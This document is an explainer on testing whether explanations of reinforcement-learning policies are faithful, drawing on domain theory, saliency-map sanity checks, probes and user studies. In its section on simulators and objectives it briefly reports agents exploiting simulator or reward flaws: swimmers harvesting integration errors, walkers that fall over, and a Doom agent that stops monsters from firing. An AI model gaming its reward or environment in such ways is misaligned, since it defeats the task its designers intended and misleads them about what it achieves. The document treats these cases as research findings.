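# Validating explanations of learned policies against independent domain theory

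## What are a learned policy, an explanation of it and a domain theory?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent tries actions, receives a numerical score for what follows, and adjusts itself to raise the score. It learns a policy, which is a rule, usually a neural network, that turns what the agent observes into an action. Such policies play board games, set prices and fly aircraft, but nobody can see why a policy acts as it does by reading the thousands or millions of numbers inside the network. Researchers therefore construct explanations, which they then have to test. For some tasks, a body of theory about the domain existed long before the agent did, such as the physics of flight or the mathematics of a solved game. Validating an explanation against domain theory means checking it against that older knowledge.

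### A small flying example

In Lunar Lander, a simple simulated game, a spacecraft must land on a pad between two flags. The *state* is the situation at one moment: the craft's position, velocity, orientation and rate of rotation, and whether its legs touch the ground. The *action* is to fire the main, left or right engine, or none. The *reward* is the number that the simulator returns after each action. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, by Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, uses the game as a test case and lists the reward's components: 100 points for a safe landing, minus 100 for a crash, penalties for using fuel, and smaller "shaping" amounts that favour a stable angle, low speed, leg contact and closeness to the pad.

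The agent learns to maximise the *return*, which is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

Here $R$ is the reward at each step and $\gamma$, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the value used in those experiments, a landing bonus of 100 points counts for about 37 when $k$ is 100 and about 13 when $k$ is 200.

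A *value function* gives the expected return from a state under a given policy $\pi$. The Q-value $q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards. For a lander falling fast near the ground, the Q-value of firing the main engine should be far above that of doing nothing. Many agents learn estimates of these Q-values and take the action with the highest one. A policy is *optimal* if no other policy has a higher expected return from any state. Optimality depends on the reward as written, so if a lander's reward for staying upright exceeds its penalty for using fuel, it may get a high return by hovering.

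### Kinds of explanation

An explanation of a policy is worth testing only if it makes a claim that could be false. Explanations make quite different kinds of claims. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) reviewed more than 250 papers and found 176 works that explain a whole policy, 90 that explain single actions and only 13 that explain a sequence of actions.

An *attribution* divides the credit for an output among the inputs. A typical one comes from van Zijl (2022), in *Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Increase Transparency of Reinforcement Learning*, a thesis on flight control: a trained lander increases its main thrust when it is not above the pad. The usual way to divide the credit is the Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing out what a group of players achieves together. Let the players join one at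 a time in random order, note how much the total changes when player $i$ joins, and average that change over all possible orders. In symbols:

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(|F|-|C|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\bigr]$$

$F$ is the set of all players, $C$ is a group that does not include $i$, and $v(C)$ is what that group achieves alone. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $C$ come before $i$. In a parliament where two parties hold 49 seats each and a third holds 2, any two parties make a majority, so each party's Shapley value is one third. Shapley proved that only this division meets four conditions: the credits add up to what all the players achieve together, players who contribute equally get equal credit, a player who never changes what a group achieves gets none, and when games are combined, their credits combine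 in the same proportions.

For a policy, the players are the features of the state, and $v(C)$ is the probability of the action when only the features in $C$ are known. But a policy has no defined output when some features are unknown. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, show how much the explanation depends on the way this output is defined. In their example, two self-driving cars reach a junction where a sign gives a direction and a distance. The cars behave identically when they see the whole sign, and both turn right. Car A follows the direction and would choose at random without it. Car B would turn right on seeing either the direction or the distance. For car A, the direction gets all the credit, 0.5, because knowing it raises the probability of turning right from 0.5 to 1. For car B, each feature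 gets 0.25.

Their own solution averages the policy's action over the states it visits that share the known features. But a feature the policy never uses can then receive credit if it is correlated with one the policy uses. Treating the features as independent removes that problem but introduces impossible states, such as a lander high in the air with its legs on the ground. Beechey and colleagues also separate the explanation of an action from the explanation of its outcome. If both roads from the junction are equally long, the sign explains the turn but does not affect the distance travelled.

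*Reward decomposition* splits the expected return into one named part for each type of reward $c$, so that $Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$. It can support a claim such as "the lander fires its main engine here because the lower risk of a crash outweighs the fuel used." Juozapaitis and colleagues checked such parts in a grid world small enough to solve exactly. Two learning methods produced parts with almost no error. A third, called HRA, trained each part as if that part alone would choose every future action, and its parts were very inaccurate. In the cell directly below a treasure, the HRA agent kept walking into a wall until the episode ended. The decomposition showed that this happened because the "gold" part of the value included gold that the agent could have fetched later but never did. The decomposition therefore explained the agent's choice correctly, even though its values were wrong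 as predictions of the reward the agent would earn.

A *surrogate* is a simpler, human-readable policy that imitates the network. A surrogate for the lander might contain the rule "if the craft is low and falling fast, fire the main engine". Decision trees, which are branching sets of if-then rules, are the most common form, accounting for 17 of the 34 surrogate works Saulières counted. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) builds a surrogate by running the trained agent for 1,000 episodes, recording every state and the action taken there, and fitting a tree or a regression to the record. The standard measure of success is *fidelity*, the share of states in which the surrogate and the network choose the same action.

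A copy's fidelity to the original policy does not determine how well it performs. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), one copy of a Ms. Pac-Man agent had 82.9% fidelity and played badly, while a copy of a RoadRunner agent had 54.7% and outscored the original. A copy can also agree closely with the original on recorded states but behave differently when it is in control. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a tree that copied a network balancing a pole on a cart. Its outputs were close to the network's on the same states, but when the tree controlled the cart, it switched rapidly between opposite forces where the network had pushed smoothly. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) used trees that matched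 their policies in over 99% of sampled states, but those policies were randomly generated logical rules for a maze, which are about the easiest kind of policy for a tree to copy.

A *probe* is a small model trained to read a given quantity out of a network's internal activity. For the lander, the claim might be that the activity encodes the time left before touchdown. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes on an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. For each square, the probes predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box from it, far better than the same kind of probe could from the board alone. But a network can encode information without using it, so Bush and colleagues also added the probe's learned vector to the activity to try to make the agent walk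 a longer route than it otherwise would. Depending on the layer, this worked in 90% to 99% of attempts, against roughly 30% for random vectors. The matching intervention on box routes worked less often, in 56% to 81% of attempts.

A *mechanistic* account goes further by identifying what the network's parts do. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied the same type of Sokoban network and claim that 59 of its 96 internal channels hold the planned moves, while particular weights extend the plan square by square. Erasing what those 59 channels had stored cut the rate of solved puzzles by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. To compare equal numbers of channels, they also erased 37 randomly chosen planning channels, which still cut the rate by 41.3%. The account is partial because they could not work out what 21 of the channels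 do.

The last kind of explanation is a *verbal* account of strategy, such as "the lander first cancels its sideways drift and then descends". An expert may write one after watching the agent, or a language model may generate it. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) first distills the policy into a decision tree and bases the explanation on the tree. Qian and colleagues likewise have a language model put their surrogates into words. In both cases the sentences describe a copy of the policy, so any mismatch between the copy and the agent carries over into the explanation.

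### Plausible and faithful

The most important distinction here is between an explanation's plausibility and its faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as "how convincing the interpretation is to humans" and faithfulness as "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model". It describes a hypothetical language-processing system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. A follow-up by Jacovi and Goldberg, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), treats plausibility as independent of both the model's correctness and the interpretation's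 faithfulness.

Two of their guidelines bear on domain theory. The first is that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in measuring faithfulness, because it measures plausibility. The second is that "gold labels", meaning human-provided right answers to the task, should play no part either, because a model's mistakes need explaining as much as its successes. The second guideline makes it harder to use a theory as a check, since a theory's best solution is a gold label in this sense. I think this problem can be avoided in principle by using the theory to work out what one would observe if the explanation were true, and then checking for it, instead of scoring the explanation by its resemblance to the best solution.

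Jacovi and Goldberg also expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, and they ask for faithfulness to be judged by degree rather than as a yes or no. But according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers can assess faithfulness only through proxies, whose results vary across tasks and models. The evidence is even more limited in reinforcement learning, where only 55 of the 238 papers that Saulières places squarely in the field compare their explanations with those of another method.

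### Three separate questions

There are three separate questions here: whether the policy acts well, whether the explanation is true of the policy, and whether the explanation agrees with the domain theory. Scores and simulations answer the first, and interventions on the agent provide evidence about the second. The third requires only comparing the explanation with a textbook. It is easy to assume that an explanation is true of the policy because it agrees with the theory. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) warns against this, since a correct argument for solving the task is not the same as an account of how the model solved it.

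For example, suppose a lander descends straight down, without air, on an engine of limited thrust. According to classical control theory, it uses the least fuel if it falls freely, then burns at full thrust from the last moment that still allows a soft touchdown. Suppose one policy does this, while another fires in short bursts all the way down and wastes fuel.

| | Explanation true of the policy | Explanation false of the policy |
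|---|---|---|
| **Policy burns late, near the optimum** | "It waits for the last safe moment, then burns." Agrees with the theory. | "It fires in bursts to hold a low speed." Disagrees with the theory. |
| **Policy burns in bursts, far from the optimum** | "It fires in bursts to hold a low speed." Disagrees with the theory. | "It waits for the last safe moment, then burns." Agrees with the theory. |

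In the bottom row, grading explanations by agreement with the optimum would fail the true explanation and pass the false one. The HRA agent at its wall is a real example of a true explanation that should disagree with the optimum. The agent was stuck because of the imaginary gold, which is not part of the exact solution of the grid world.

The conclusion in the top row is also less certain than it looks. A policy might fire the engine at the right moment because it tracks stopping distance, or because it always trained from one starting height and learned the altitude at which to fire. Both explanations match the timing the theory predicts, but at most one is a complete account of the policy. Starting the craft from a new height would distinguish them.

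### What makes a theory mature

A domain theory is an established body of results about a task and its best solutions, developed independently of the agent. It contains no claims about any particular network. Such a theory is mature if it meets three conditions. First, people have tested its predictions against measurements that could have refuted them. Second, they know where it stops working. The least-fuel descent, for example, assumes a vertical path, constant gravity and no air, so a policy that departs from it in a crosswind is not necessarily wrong. Third, people with no stake in the agent rely on the theory. Energy-maneuverability theory, which rates fighter aircraft by how quickly they can gain kinetic and potential energy, dates from the 1960s, so nobody developed it to justify a neural network's behavior.

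The shaping rewards in Lunar Lander, by contrast, amount to a small theory of good landing (staying level, going slowly, approaching the pad) that the game's designers wrote into the score on which the agent trains. An explanation that cites these rewards may well be true, but its agreement with them is weak evidence, because training pushed the agent toward the behavior they reward. Even a mature theory may not fit a given agent. Lunar Lander rewards much besides saving fuel, so the descent that uses the least fuel may not score highest.

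## Why is a plausible explanation not enough?

People tend to accept an explanation of an agent if it fits what they saw the agent do and resembles what a sensible player would do. Researchers who tested such explanations found that some had little to do with the agent. When given others, people did no better than chance at predicting what the agent would do next or identifying what it was trained to do.

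### Saliency maps of Atari agents

A *saliency map* is a heat map laid over the image an agent sees, marking the regions where a change would most affect the network's output. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims based on saliency maps in 11 of them. Nearly all the claims were about agents playing Atari video games. All 46 relied on the assumption that the agent was attending to the bright regions. Forty also offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, such as that an agent in a racing game recognises the colours of dawn and gets ready for the next race. Only three came with any further experiment.

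Some of the claims would be hard to test. It is unclear, for example, what observation would count against the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Others are easy to test, such as the claim that one Ms. Pac-Man agent was memorising positions. Maps of the agent suggested this, so the researchers placed an extra pellet beside a path it had followed in training. The agent ignored the pellet and repeated its old moves, as the explanation predicted.

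Atrey and colleagues ran three tests on agents they had trained, using versions of the games that let them change the game itself, such as where the bricks are, and not just the pixels. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. When an agent opens a tunnel through the wall, the map often highlights it, and a popular explanation is that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the highlight should move with the tunnel when the whole wall is shifted sideways. Instead, the highlight faded when the bricks moved left and grew stronger when they moved right. Mirroring the ball and paddle along with the bricks did not restore the pattern.

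The other two tests used Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as bright on the saliency maps as the agent's own character, which suggested that the agent used the score to guide its route. The researchers reset the score at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. These changes altered how much reward the agent collected, typically because it died early, but the score stayed about as bright as in a normal game. The last hypothesis was that enemies grow brighter as they approach because the agent has learned to spot and avoid them. When the researchers moved enemies nearer or farther away, the correlation between distance and brightness stayed within 0.07 of zero on the type of saliency map they examined most closely.

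None of the three explanations held up. The 46 published claims may still be true, since Atrey and colleagues did not retest them. The Breakout test measured brightness, not where the agent aimed, so it showed only that the agent's aim could not be inferred from the map. The agent may still aim at some tunnels. In the score test, the map correctly indicated that the agent's play depended on the score, but it did not show how. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to suggest hypotheses and then testing them by experiment.

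### Maps that barely depend on the network

A saliency map can fail in a more basic way if it barely depends on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the learned weights of image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the map each time. A map that reflects what the network has learned should change substantially as those weights are replaced. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM barely changed, while plain gradients and GradCAM passed the test.

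A third group of methods would have misled anyone judging by eye. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised many of the network's layers. Yet the correlation between the old and new maps, taking into account whether each pixel counted for or against the label, dropped to zero almost at once. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels so that the network could only memorise them. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise it. An edge detector produces similar pictures without using a network.

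*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the result of a sanity check depends on the images. When a picture contained several objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed the check. So a method that fails the original check may still be useful for some tasks. The paper also notes that the correct saliency map is generally unknown.

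*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) applied these checks to reinforcement learning, testing five methods on 1,000 states from each of four games. One method, Noise Sensitivity, blurs small regions of the screen and measures the effect. Of the 46 claims in the earlier survey, 11 were based on this type of map. Randomising the network's output layer changed the Noise Sensitivity maps less than it changed the maps from a simpler method that covers patches of the screen.

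### What people learn from explanations

Even an explanation that contains nothing false can mislead. Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, showed people ten videos of an agent in a grid of four connected rooms. The agent had trained in one room and usually failed when it started in another. Viewers then saw three videos from the unfamiliar room and had to pick the one that showed this agent, so guessing would be right 33.3% of the time. People who had watched randomly chosen training videos were right 4% of the time, and people who had watched the moments when the agent's choice of action was most certain were right 14.58% of the time. The method under test first steered the agent to unfamiliar places, then recorded what it did from there. People who had watched those videos were right 36.38% of the time,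 barely above chance.

Every video was real, but the first two groups saw only an agent that did well, and Frost and colleagues noticed that many participants assumed an agent that succeeds in one situation will succeed everywhere. Each group had only ten people, so the exact percentages are uncertain. In a second task, predicting whether the agent would succeed, the three groups scored between 63% and 69%, with no significant difference.

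The form of an explanation may also matter less than one would expect from psychology, which finds that people often explain things to each other by contrast ("why this and not that?"). Narayanan and colleagues gave participants either a complete decision tree for an agent in a maze or a contrastive tree, which listed only the agent's departures from a simple rule the participants had memorised. Complete trees worked better on at least one measure, such as speed, when they were the same size as the contrastive trees or smaller. When the complete trees were about twice as large, there was no significant difference. All the trees were accurate by design, so the study did not test whether people can spot a false one. It also excluded 36 of its 87 participants because they failed the practice questions.

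The largest recent comparison is less encouraging. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents on different rewards: eating dots, hunting ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as fast as possible. One hundred people then tried to identify an agent's goal from an explanation, a task where guessing would be right 25% of the time.

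| Explanation shown | Correct answers | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment from training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of the next 40 rewards | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action in words | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People felt they understood the description in words almost as well as the video, but their answers based on it were close to guesses. Even when they were "very confident" in those answers, they were right only 20.8% of the time. People rated the reward forecast lowest, yet their answers with it were the second most accurate. Most of that advantage came from one goal, losing a life, which people could recognise from the minus signs. With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals.

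Explanations can help, however. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), people had to work out why an agent had run into trouble after someone moved, blocked or removed an object. With an explanation, 64.86% of answers were correct, against 26.52% without one. Participants were also more satisfied with the explanations, but a researcher who measured only satisfaction could not tell this case from the one in the table.

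### Explanations written by language models

A language model can write a fluent explanation of an agent from almost no information about it. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* describes a simulated search-and-rescue task in which some agents cleared rubble as soon as they found it, while others explored every room first. In situations that fitted both strategies, GPT-4, a model from 2023, tended to fill the gap by assuming that the agent was there to rescue people. It correctly explained none of the exploring agents' ambiguous moves when it saw only examples of the agent's states and actions, but it identified the strategy 90% of the time when it received the relevant branch of a decision tree fitted to the agent.

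The tree-based explanations also helped the 29 participants predict the agent's next move, about as well as explanations by a human expert did. But participants could not reliably detect made-up content. Some even preferred explanations they knew did not match the agent's strategy, because those explanations might have been true of another agent.

In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) measured how accurate fluent explanations are. They trained three agents in Crafter, a survival game. One was rewarded for seeking diamonds, one was rewarded for hoarding items and one was penalised for attacking monsters. A language model wrote explanations and, in a separate step, turned each one into five predictions of the form "if the situation changed like this, the agent would do that". The researchers then ran the policy in the changed situations and counted the correct predictions.

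Explanations that Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model from 2025, wrote without any tools scored 0.99 out of 1 for fluency and 0.98 for relevance, but only 0.14 for faithfulness. Giving the model standard explanation tools raised faithfulness only to 0.17 or 0.18, and asking it to reflect on and revise its draft also gave 0.18. The score rose to 0.46, with little change in fluency, when the system split the draft into separate claims, tested them by editing the situation and running the policy, and dropped those that failed. Stronger models may do better. The faithfulness test covers only the predictions drawn from each explanation, so 0.46 is not the share of statements that are true.

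The same study found that background knowledge can be mistaken for insight into a model. On three familiar datasets, where guessing would score 0.5, the language model with no tools scored 0.74, the best of all the methods. Kim and colleagues then retrained each classifier without its most important input. On data about criminal reoffending, the score without tools fell from 0.78 to 0.54. The language model had mostly described how anyone would expect such a classifier to work.

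### What the usual substitutes miss

Without a known right answer, researchers use other signs of quality. User ratings are the easiest to collect. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) sums up the assumption behind them: "If enough people feel that they understand, then they do." The Ms. Pac-Man results contradict this assumption. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) likewise concludes that ratings are not enough and proposes measuring what people can do with an explanation.

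Expert approval adds knowledge of the task, but not of the agent. In one chess study, experts marked the pieces that mattered in a set of puzzles, and the researchers compared these with the pieces that saliency maps highlighted. Huber and colleagues point out that this comparison measures how well the maps match human reasoning, not how accurately they describe the agent. If an agent wins in an unusual way, an expert would probably reject an accurate explanation of it.

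Agreement between methods is reassuring only if they fail independently. Guided GradCAM is partly computed from Guided Backpropagation, so it is unsurprising that both were insensitive to randomised weights. In the Amidar score test, three kinds of saliency map gave similarly misleading results.

We cannot tell from a surrogate's fidelity how the policy reaches its choice. Kim and colleagues describe two agents that take the same action in the same state but follow different rules. Exact methods have the same problem. *STACHE* (2025) exhaustively searches small, discrete environments for the connected region of states in which the agent's action stays the same. This region matches the policy's choices exactly, but many internal computations could produce it.

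One can also remove what an explanation marks as important and see what changes. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the common version, in which a bigger drop in the agent's performance counts as higher fidelity. This does involve the agent, but blurring or blacking out part of a screen can create images that the game would never produce, and the result can depend on what fills the gap. There is also more than one reasonable way to keep score. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that accepted criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of those criteria are:

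$$\text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x^{R}), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R})$$

Here $s(x)$ is the probability of the chosen action given the full input, $x^R$ keeps only the features that the explanation names, and $x^{\setminus R}$ removes them. A faithful explanation should have low sufficiency (the named features are enough) and high comprehensiveness (the action depends on them). Suppose a lander that sees its height, speed and angle is certain to fire its engine, and consider these made-up probabilities with some of the inputs missing:

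| Explanation | Probability with only that feature | Probability without it | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Because of its height" | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| "Because of its speed" | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Height does best on the first criterion and speed on the second. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the explanation's purpose must determine which criterion to use.

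A rough explanation can fail when conditions change, which is usually when someone needs it. In the four-room study, a rough model that fitted the training room gave the wrong answer in the next one. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* takes the view that an explanation only has to be useful, noting that people get by with rough mental models of each other and of their pets. That view is reasonable while conditions stay the same.

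Rachum and colleagues propose a stricter measure of usefulness. They plan to break agents on purpose, give a language-model programmer one explanation method at a time, and score each method by how much of the lost performance the programmer restores. There are no results yet. They predict that in at least one case an explanation will lead to a worse repair than no explanation would, by pointing to a real symptom that is not the cause. They also concede that a method might help with repairs without improving anyone's understanding of the agent.

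The more informative studies had a reference answer that did not depend on anyone's opinion. Towers and colleagues knew each agent's goal because they had chosen its reward, and Kim and colleagues could run the policy. But knowing the reward does not reveal how a policy earns it, and the questions in the Crafter test came from the explanation being tested, so an explanation that made a few simple claims could lead to easy questions. Researchers can get a firmer answer by planting a known mechanism in a network, but a policy trained for a real task has no planted mechanism to check against. Checking an explanation of such a policy requires a standard that is independent of both the explainer and the audience, and specific enough for researchers to predict, before running the test, which changes in the situation should change the action.

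## When can a domain theory serve as ground truth?

Nobody can look up in a domain theory whether an explanation of a policy is true. The check has to go through a prediction, in four steps:

1. The theory establishes what holds in the task, such as how much height a falling craft needs in order to stop.
2. The explanation claims that the policy uses some quantity or follows some rule.
3. These two claims, together with assumptions about the simulator, the training and the measurements, imply how the policy will act in a particular situation, or how its internal activity will change.
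4. Someone sets up that situation and observes what happens.

Take the lander's vertical descent without air. Suppose that gravity pulls at 2 m/s² and that the engine at full thrust cancels gravity and slows the craft by a further 2 m/s². If burning fuel barely changes the craft's mass, stopping from speed $v$ takes a distance of

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2 \times 2} = \frac{v^2}{4}$$

The descent that uses the least fuel starts the burn when the remaining height equals the stopping distance $d$. A craft released at rest from 200 m reaches 20 m/s after falling 100 m and needs all of the remaining 100 m to stop. Suppose a policy trained from that height starts the burn at 100 m, and someone explains that it compares its height with its stopping distance. If the explanation is correct, the policy should start the burn at 200 m when released from 400 m.

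Every step can fail. The simulated engine may be weaker than documented, which makes the formula wrong for this craft. The explanation may be too vague to imply anything, as with "it manages its energy well", which fits almost any burn. The prediction may rest on a false assumption, such as that the network can act at any moment, when it acts only ten times a second and fires a little late. The observation may not show what it is meant to show. For example, a probe may find the speed in a network's activity although the network never uses it.

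### Knowing the task is not knowing the network

Even a complete theory of a task does not determine how a network performs it. There are 120 ways to reorder five objects, and mathematicians fully understand how these reorderings combine. Researchers have trained small networks to take two reorderings and give the result of doing one after the other. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) argued that the networks represent each reordering as a matrix and multiply the matrices. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) examined the same kind of network and concluded that it sorts the reorderings into blocks of related ones, such as all those that send the first object to the same place. Both accounts are mathematically sound, so researchers could not use the theory to choose between them.

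Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure in the weights that both accounts had missed, and proposed a third account that combines them. They tested it with a program that builds the idealised network it describes, calculates how far the real network can stray from that ideal, and returns a minimum accuracy. This minimum holds even if the account is wrong, but a poor account makes it too low to be useful. Using the new account, the program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, three times faster than trying every input. They could get no useful guarantee from the earlier accounts alone. For the other 55% of networks, the new account may be incomplete too.

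A similar dispute arose over how networks add numbers as on a clock face, where 8 + 6 = 2, although both sides agreed about the arithmetic itself. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reported that networks with slightly different designs learn two different algorithms for this. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) re-examined the published networks in *On the geometry and topology of representations* and concluded that both use the same algorithm.

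A theory can therefore test only explanations that someone has proposed, and only if five conditions hold. Researchers can check each condition, and each has failed in practice.

### The theory must hold in the training environment

A physical theory describes the world, but most agents learn in a simulator. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes about programs that improve designs by simulated evolution, describes creatures that Karl Sims evolved to swim. Some moved at unrealistic speeds by rapidly twitching small body parts. The simulator used Euler's method, which treats speed and force as constant during each short time step, and with fast motion the errors accumulated into free energy. A weight on a spring shows why twitching pays. If it swings with angular frequency $\omega$ and the time step is $\Delta t$, Euler's method multiplies its energy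 at every step:

$$E_{n+1} = (1 + \omega^2 \Delta t^2)\,E_n$$

With a time step of 0.01 seconds, a slow swing ($\omega = 1$ per second) takes 69 seconds to double its energy, and a swing ten times as fast takes 0.7 seconds. An explanation of these creatures based on real hydrodynamics would be false, even if it described fish accurately.

Learned simulators have the same weakness. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts the case of an agent that trained inside a neural network imitating the video game Doom. In the real game, the player has to dodge fireballs shot by monsters, but the agent found ways of moving that stopped the imitation monsters from shooting at all. Even a theory that experts trust can fail in this way outside its usual range. Physicists gave an evolutionary search a well-tested model of the forces between carbon atoms, and the search found very low energies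 by placing all the atoms at the same point.

One test is to run the theory's solution in the training environment and see whether it performs as well as the theory predicts. The agent may still find a flaw in a region that this solution never visits, so it also helps to track a conserved quantity, such as energy, while the agent acts.

### The agent and the theory must have the same objective

Sims also tried to evolve creatures that walk, scoring them by their average speed during ten simulated seconds. They evolved to be tall and fall over, which moved them fast enough to score well. The physics of falling was correct here, but the theory of efficient walking did not apply, because the score rewarded speed however a creature achieved it.

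The mismatch can be subtler among serious engineering methods. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (2023) compares optimal control, the established mathematical approach, with a network trained by reinforcement learning to race drones. Optimal control usually plans a path first and then makes the drone follow it. The network was trained directly on the racing task and flew better, which the paper attributes mainly to a better objective rather than better optimisation of the same one. Grading the network by its distance from the planned path would have penalised the behaviour that made it faster. *Race to Recovery* (2026), on autonomous car racing, gives the same explanation. It also describes a policy that set superhuman lap times in the game Gran Turismo after training with a reward for progress along the centre line and a penalty for hitting walls, rather than a reward for lap time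 itself.

One can check for a mismatch by scoring the theory's solution with the agent's own reward. If the agent clearly scores higher, the theory's solution is not optimal for that reward. If the agent scores lower, it may have learned the task imperfectly. The comparison should also account for discounting, since a forager that gives less weight to later rewards should leave a patch of food later.

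### The theory must not be built into the setup

Agreement with a theory is weak evidence if designers built the theory into the reward, as with Lunar Lander's shaping rewards. The same applies to air-combat agents whose rewards include energy terms.

The agent's inputs are easier to overlook. In *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues (2022) trained agents to collect reward from two patches whose yield falls while the agent stands in them. According to the marginal value theorem, the standard theory in ecology, a forager should leave a patch when its current yield drops below the average yield of the whole environment. The researchers deliberately made each patch fade from white to black in proportion to its yield, because animals can often see how much food is left. Finding the current yield in the network's activity would therefore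 show little more than that the network encodes what is on the screen. Finding the average yield would be more informative, because the screen didn't display it.

A suspect reward or input can be tested by removing it and retraining the agent. If the same behaviour returns, the agent did not need that reward or input to learn it.

The theory can also shape an explanation by supplying its vocabulary. An analyst who searches a network for the theory's quantities may find them because the search is flexible enough to find almost anything. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, demonstrated this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network can compute this in several ways, such as by checking that at least one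 input is true and that they are not both true, or by checking separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first".

Méloux and colleagues looked for neurons that might hold the intermediate results of each of two candidate algorithms. To test each match, they copied those neurons' activity from one run into another and checked whether the output changed as it would under that algorithm. Both candidates passed perfectly, each in several places in the same network, so someone who had started with only one would have reported a complete success.

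Two useful controls are to repeat the search with a rival algorithm and to repeat it on an untrained network. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues ran the second control on agents with memory in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020). On some tasks, the internal states of untrained networks often matched the theory's about as well as those of trained networks did.

### All the best solutions must be known

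Many tasks have more than one best solution, and an agent that picks a different one from the textbook has not made a mistake. Mikulik and colleagues used two-armed bandits, in which the agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines with unknown odds. The best strategy is to calculate the Gittins index of each machine from its own record of wins and losses, then play the machine with the higher index. If both machines start with the same prospects, their first indices are equal and either first choice is optimal. The theory therefore can't be used to check an explanation of why an agent tries the left machine first.

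Mikulik and colleagues therefore compared the agents by the reward they collected rather than by their actions. This treats all optimal policies alike, but it discards information, because two agents can earn the same reward for different reasons. When the task is small enough, it is better to list every optimal action in each state and check whether the agent always chooses one of them. An explanation can also predict how the agent will choose among equally good actions, but the theory cannot confirm that prediction.

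### Rival explanations must predict something different

The lander that fires at 100 m might be tracking its stopping distance, firing at a fixed height it learned, or firing halfway down. All three explanations predict the same thing when it starts from the height where it trained.

| Start | Compares height with stopping distance | Always fires at 100 m | Fires halfway down |
|---|---|---|---|
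| 200 m, at rest | fires at 100 m | fires at 100 m | fires at 100 m |
| 400 m, at rest | fires at 200 m | fires at 100 m, crashes | fires at 200 m |
| 400 m, already falling at 20 m/s | fires at 250 m | fires at 100 m, crashes | fires at 200 m, crashes |

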